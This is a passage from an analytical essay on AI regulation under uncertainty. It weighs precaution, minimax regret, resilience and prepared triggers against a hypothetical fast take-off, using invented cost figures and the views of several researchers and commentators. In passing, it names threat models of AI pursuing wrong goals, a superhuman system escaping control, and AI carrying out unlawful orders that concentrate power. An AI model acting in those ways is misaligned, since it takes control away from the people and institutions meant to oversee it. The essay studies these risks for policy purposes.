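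Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on such numbers. AI risk has neither a record of past cases nor a precise model, so each estimate is a personal judgement. They compare AI risk with the risk from the asteroid 2024 YR4. In early 2025, astronomers briefly put its chance of hitting Earth at about 3 per cent, then ruled out a collision after more measurements. The asteroid was always going to hit or miss, and the 3 per cent reflected only what astronomers didn't yet know. Narayanan and Kapoor call the danger that AI catastrophically pursues the wrong goals "speculative" in this sense, and want research that could show whether the true risk is zero.

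They are right that the estimates are poor. But a legislature that refuses to estimate the probability of disaster still has to decide whether to pass the precaution, and rejecting it makes sense only if the probability is below the limit. The calculation is most useful for finding how unlikely a disaster would have to be for doing nothing to be the better choice.

### Precaution has risks of its own

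The precautionary principle is the best-known alternative to this arithmetic. In the mild version that governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In the example, legislators who followed this principle could not demand proof of a coming take-off before acting, but they would still have to decide which measures are cost-effective, and for that they would again need the 2 per cent limit.

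Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require an activity to stop until its developers show that it is safe. Suppose a complete halt to automated AI research would prevent the disaster but cause losses of 3,000, mostly from delays to medicines and other benefits.

| Choice | Total cost if the disaster comes | Total cost if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10,000 | 0 |
| Take the precaution | 5,100 | 100 |
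| Halt the research | 3,000 | 3,000 |

A regulator who looks only at the worst outcome would choose the halt, even if the chance of disaster was one in a million. A regulator who compares expected costs would choose the halt over the cheaper precaution only if that chance was above 58 per cent.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions create risks too. A regulator who applied the strong precautionary principle consistently would have to forbid the activity, the precaution against it, and doing nothing, so the principle gives no guidance. People who think it gives guidance are usually considering only some of the risks.

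The objection is strong in this example. Suppose a halt gives officials powers they might abuse, and the abuse would add a cost of 10,000. Even if the chance of abuse is one in a million, the worst outcome of a halt is now 13,000, which is worse than doing nothing, so the choice is reversed. Expected cost changes much less. If the cheaper precaution carried a 1 per cent chance of the same abuse, its expected cost would rise from 100 to 200 and the limit from 2 to 4 per cent.

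Sunstein accepted special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators also weigh the costs of the precautions and the dangers they create. A fast take-off fits that description fairly well, but the abuse of emergency powers might also be a catastrophe of unknown probability.

### Choosing the smallest regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule in 1951 that needs no probabilities and is less extreme than looking only at the worst outcome. The decision-maker works out the regret of each choice in each possible future, which is how much worse the result would be than if they had made the best choice for that future. They then pick the choice whose greatest regret is smallest.

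| Choice | Regret if the disaster comes | Regret if it doesn't | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 7,000 | 0 | 7,000 |
| Take the precaution | 2,100 | 100 | 2,100 |
| Halt the research | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The cheap precaution wins, and most people would probably choose it without doing the arithmetic. But if the halt cost 2,000 instead of 3,000, the halt would win. The result changes when the halt's cost falls below 2,550, and nobody can estimate the value of delayed medicines that precisely.

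Ignoring probability can also lead to bad decisions. If the halt isn't available, minimising the greatest regret always gives the same answer as assuming the disaster has a 50 per cent chance. A legislator with excellent evidence that the true figure was one in a million would still have to accept the loss of 100. The rule is a reasonable argument for measures that sacrifice little and might save a great deal, but a weak one for measures that sacrifice a lot.

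Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a related test they call robustness, which favours policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. For example, if the precaution also saved 80 by preventing ordinary cyberattacks, its net cost would be 20 and the limit would fall from 2 to 0.4 per cent. If it saved 100 or more that way, it would be worth taking even if nobody ever built superintelligence.

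### The case for resilience

Most measures that Narayanan and Kapoor support pass this test. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. They oppose "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open models.

They doubt that anyone could enforce such limits for long. Many organisations know how to build capable models, and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need more and more intrusive controls. The limits might also make society more fragile. If thousands of businesses depend on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. And if someone stole a restricted model, a country that had relied on the restriction might have few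 other defences.

Their other objection is about legitimacy. They think a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many opponents of California's SB 1047 had no money at stake but thought the government was overstepping its authority and relying on unconvincing arguments.

They don't expect a compromise to work, because one measure can reduce one danger and increase another. For example, releasing a model openly spreads power and gives more people the tools to defend themselves, but nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

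Resilience works well against many kinds of misuse. For example, restricting access to dangerous biological materials helps whether a terrorist's design came from a textbook or an AI system. Resilience works much less well against a superhuman system that escapes control, because recovery requires people and institutions that still function. Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast take-off scenarios, so they didn't design their advice for one. They do say governments should be more prepared to change course if AI doesn't develop as expected, but in a fast take-off governments might have to do so within weeks.

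### Ball's case for reacting late

Dean Ball was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In an interview recorded for the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025, he gave an 80 to 90 per cent chance of superintelligence within 20 years. Even so, he thought that most proposals to regulate AI were premature and that a democratic government is meant to be reactive.

Ball worries most about path dependency, in which an early rule shapes what comes after it. He entered the field to defend open models because they might stop a few companies from becoming too powerful, but he concedes that the models might turn out to be terrible. A law that settled the question now could lock in the wrong answer.

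Ball also gives a technical example. Developers want AI that keeps learning new skills after its release. They might achieve this by letting a model process far more text at once, and governing such a model would not be very different from governing today's. Or they might build a model that constantly rewrites its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that any test of it would soon be out of date. Ball doesn't want to write rules for either version before knowing which one will exist.

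He also expects other interests to take over any new regulator. If AI threatened the jobs of teachers or therapists, their organisations would press an office set up to handle catastrophic risks to protect those jobs. He considers 60 or 70 per cent confidence about the future enough for his own investments, but not for laws that affect many people.

Ball makes exceptions where the problem is already well defined. Quantum computers would be able to break today's encryption, so governments were right to develop replacements early. He puts defences against biological and cyber attacks in roughly the same category. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarises Ball's overall preference as being for "robust" interventions that people are unlikely to regret. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's test.

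Ball has followed his own advice. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, but OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, convinced him that the risks were closer. He then supported the milder SB 53. Ball changed his mind quickly, but California took until January 2026 to pass this fairly uncontroversial law and bring it into force, nearly 16 months after o1-preview's release in September 2024. In Chan and colleagues' example, progress takes only slightly longer than that to become ten times as fast after full automation.

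His position has kept changing. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a February 2026 post on his blog Hyperdimensional, he still opposed detailed safety standards but wanted independent bodies to check whether AI companies keep their safety promises. He compared this with financial auditing, which he estimated costs listed companies less than 0.1 per cent of revenue on average. By July, he had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes him as wanting a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. He has also joined OpenAI to work on its policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), so he now has a commercial interest in the outcome.

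### Who would hold the emergency powers

After the government restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June 2026, Ball warned in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that bad outcomes are much more likely if only a few organisations can use the best AI. Those few would probably be powerful already, and the federal government would be one of them. He also wrote that a developer recoups much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. Officials could therefore do lasting damage to a company simply by approving its model two months after a rival's.

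An emergency power over AI may also be harder to take back than one over floods or strikes. Chan and colleagues point out that a state that automates its key functions needs fewer people's cooperation to seize or consolidate power. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an unlawful order, but an AI system might carry it out. They suggest requiring government AI systems to follow the law and making sure that citizens and civil society have AI good enough to detect and contest abuses. These safeguards would impose a fairly small burden and would be useful even without a take-off.

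But power could also become concentrated if the government did nothing. IFP warns that a company that automated its research might develop AI far more capable than what the public can use, and gain large advantages in cyber operations or persuasion. Refusing to create emergency powers protects people from government abuse of those powers but leaves them more exposed to abuse by such a company.

### How much it costs to wait

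In the interview, Wiblin replied that a government may miss the deadline if it waits until the danger is visible. He added that early rules can be tried out and corrected each year. Whether to wait depends on what a government would learn by waiting and how likely it is to learn it too late.

In the earlier example, a precaution costs 100 and halves a loss of 10,000. Suppose that waiting would reveal for certain whether the disaster was coming, and that the precaution would still cost 100. If the probability of disaster is 4 per cent, acting now has an expected cost of 300, the 100 plus 4 per cent of the remaining 5,000. Waiting has an expected cost of 204 if the evidence always arrives in time, because the government pays for the precaution only when it is needed, and 400 if the evidence always arrives too late. The two choices have the same expected cost when the chance of the evidence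 arriving too late is about 49 per cent.

| Probability of the disaster | Waiting is better if the chance of being too late is below |
|---|---|
| 2% | 100% |
| 4% | 49% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 8% |

In Li and colleagues' model, which gives a rough estimate of that chance, an audit that waited for statistical proof would finish too late about nine times in ten if software improved in doublings, but almost never if it improved in steps of 1 per cent. Ball's advice is therefore good if take-off happens in many small steps, but dangerous if it happens in a few large ones.

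People who disagree about whether to wait before acting often also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Ball thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that an AI system would turn against humanity. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, sees a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and thinks full automation could take from several months to several years. Given his views on the risk and the timeline, waiting is hard to defend.

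There is also a political argument for waiting. Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, expects that proposals on superintelligence will become politically viable only once human-level AI is widely used, and that most earlier ones will miss the point. Until then, he would rather protect political institutions from unemployment, conflict and their own ignorance of AI. This is sensible if years separate human-level AI from superintelligence, but Leicht says his argument doesn't apply to a rapid intelligence explosion.

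Waiting does not guarantee lighter regulation either. IFP expects that if serious risks materialise and governments have no careful plan, voters may demand crude measures such as a ban on new data centres. Companies that want to avoid heavy-handed rules therefore have reason to support preparation.

### Measures both sides could accept

Chan and colleagues answer the sceptics by proposing to prepare measures in advance and activate them only as evidence emerges. This can make action worthwhile at a much lower probability. Suppose the government can split the cost of 100, paying 10 now to hire staff and write the rules, and the other 90 only if a trigger is met. If the trigger works perfectly, preparing is worthwhile above a probability of about 0.2 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the full precaution. With a one-in-five chance of a false alarm, the threshold for preparing is about 0.6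 per cent. Someone who put the risk at 1 per cent would reject the full precaution but should accept the preparation.

IFP makes a similar point about the politics. Some people oppose limits on AI research because they don't believe automation can speed up that research very much. If the law sets a specific threshold, they should expect nobody to reach it, so they give up little by agreeing to the law.

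| Measure | Narayanan and Kapoor | Ball | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of serious AI incidents | Support | Supports | Support |
| Stronger defences against biological and cyber attacks | Support | Supports | Support |
| Outside checks on AI companies | Support transparency rules | Wants private auditors that the government certifies | Suggest private auditors or government evaluators |
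| Slowing automated AI research | Oppose drastic restrictions | Would accept a temporary slowdown | Want governments to develop ways to do it |

The first two rows are the easiest place to start. Narayanan and Kapoor also list whistleblower protection, early warning systems and more technical expertise in government as "no regret" policies. Ball wants better screening of DNA orders and better surveillance for new diseases. All of these would be useful even without a fast take-off.

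Agreement in principle may not hold when a specific bill comes up for a vote. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. In the same article, Ball says that OpenAI should have a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents but doesn't yet have one. The company says it is working on one.

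The two sides disagree most about a legal power to slow or pause research. Even supporters of a slowdown don't yet know how to carry one out. The *Pacing the Frontier* statement, quoted in Fortune (2026), acknowledges that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to do it deliberately. Developing those tools does not commit anyone to using them, so a sceptic could reasonably support the research. Passing the power into law is a harder choice, because a government could abuse it even if no take-off came. With the invented figures, a 1 per cent chance of an abuse as costly as the disaster would add 100 to the cost of preparing and raise the limit from about 0.2 to 2.2 per cent. Adding an expiry date and requiring a court's approval would therefore do more to justify the power than a better forecast of the take-off.
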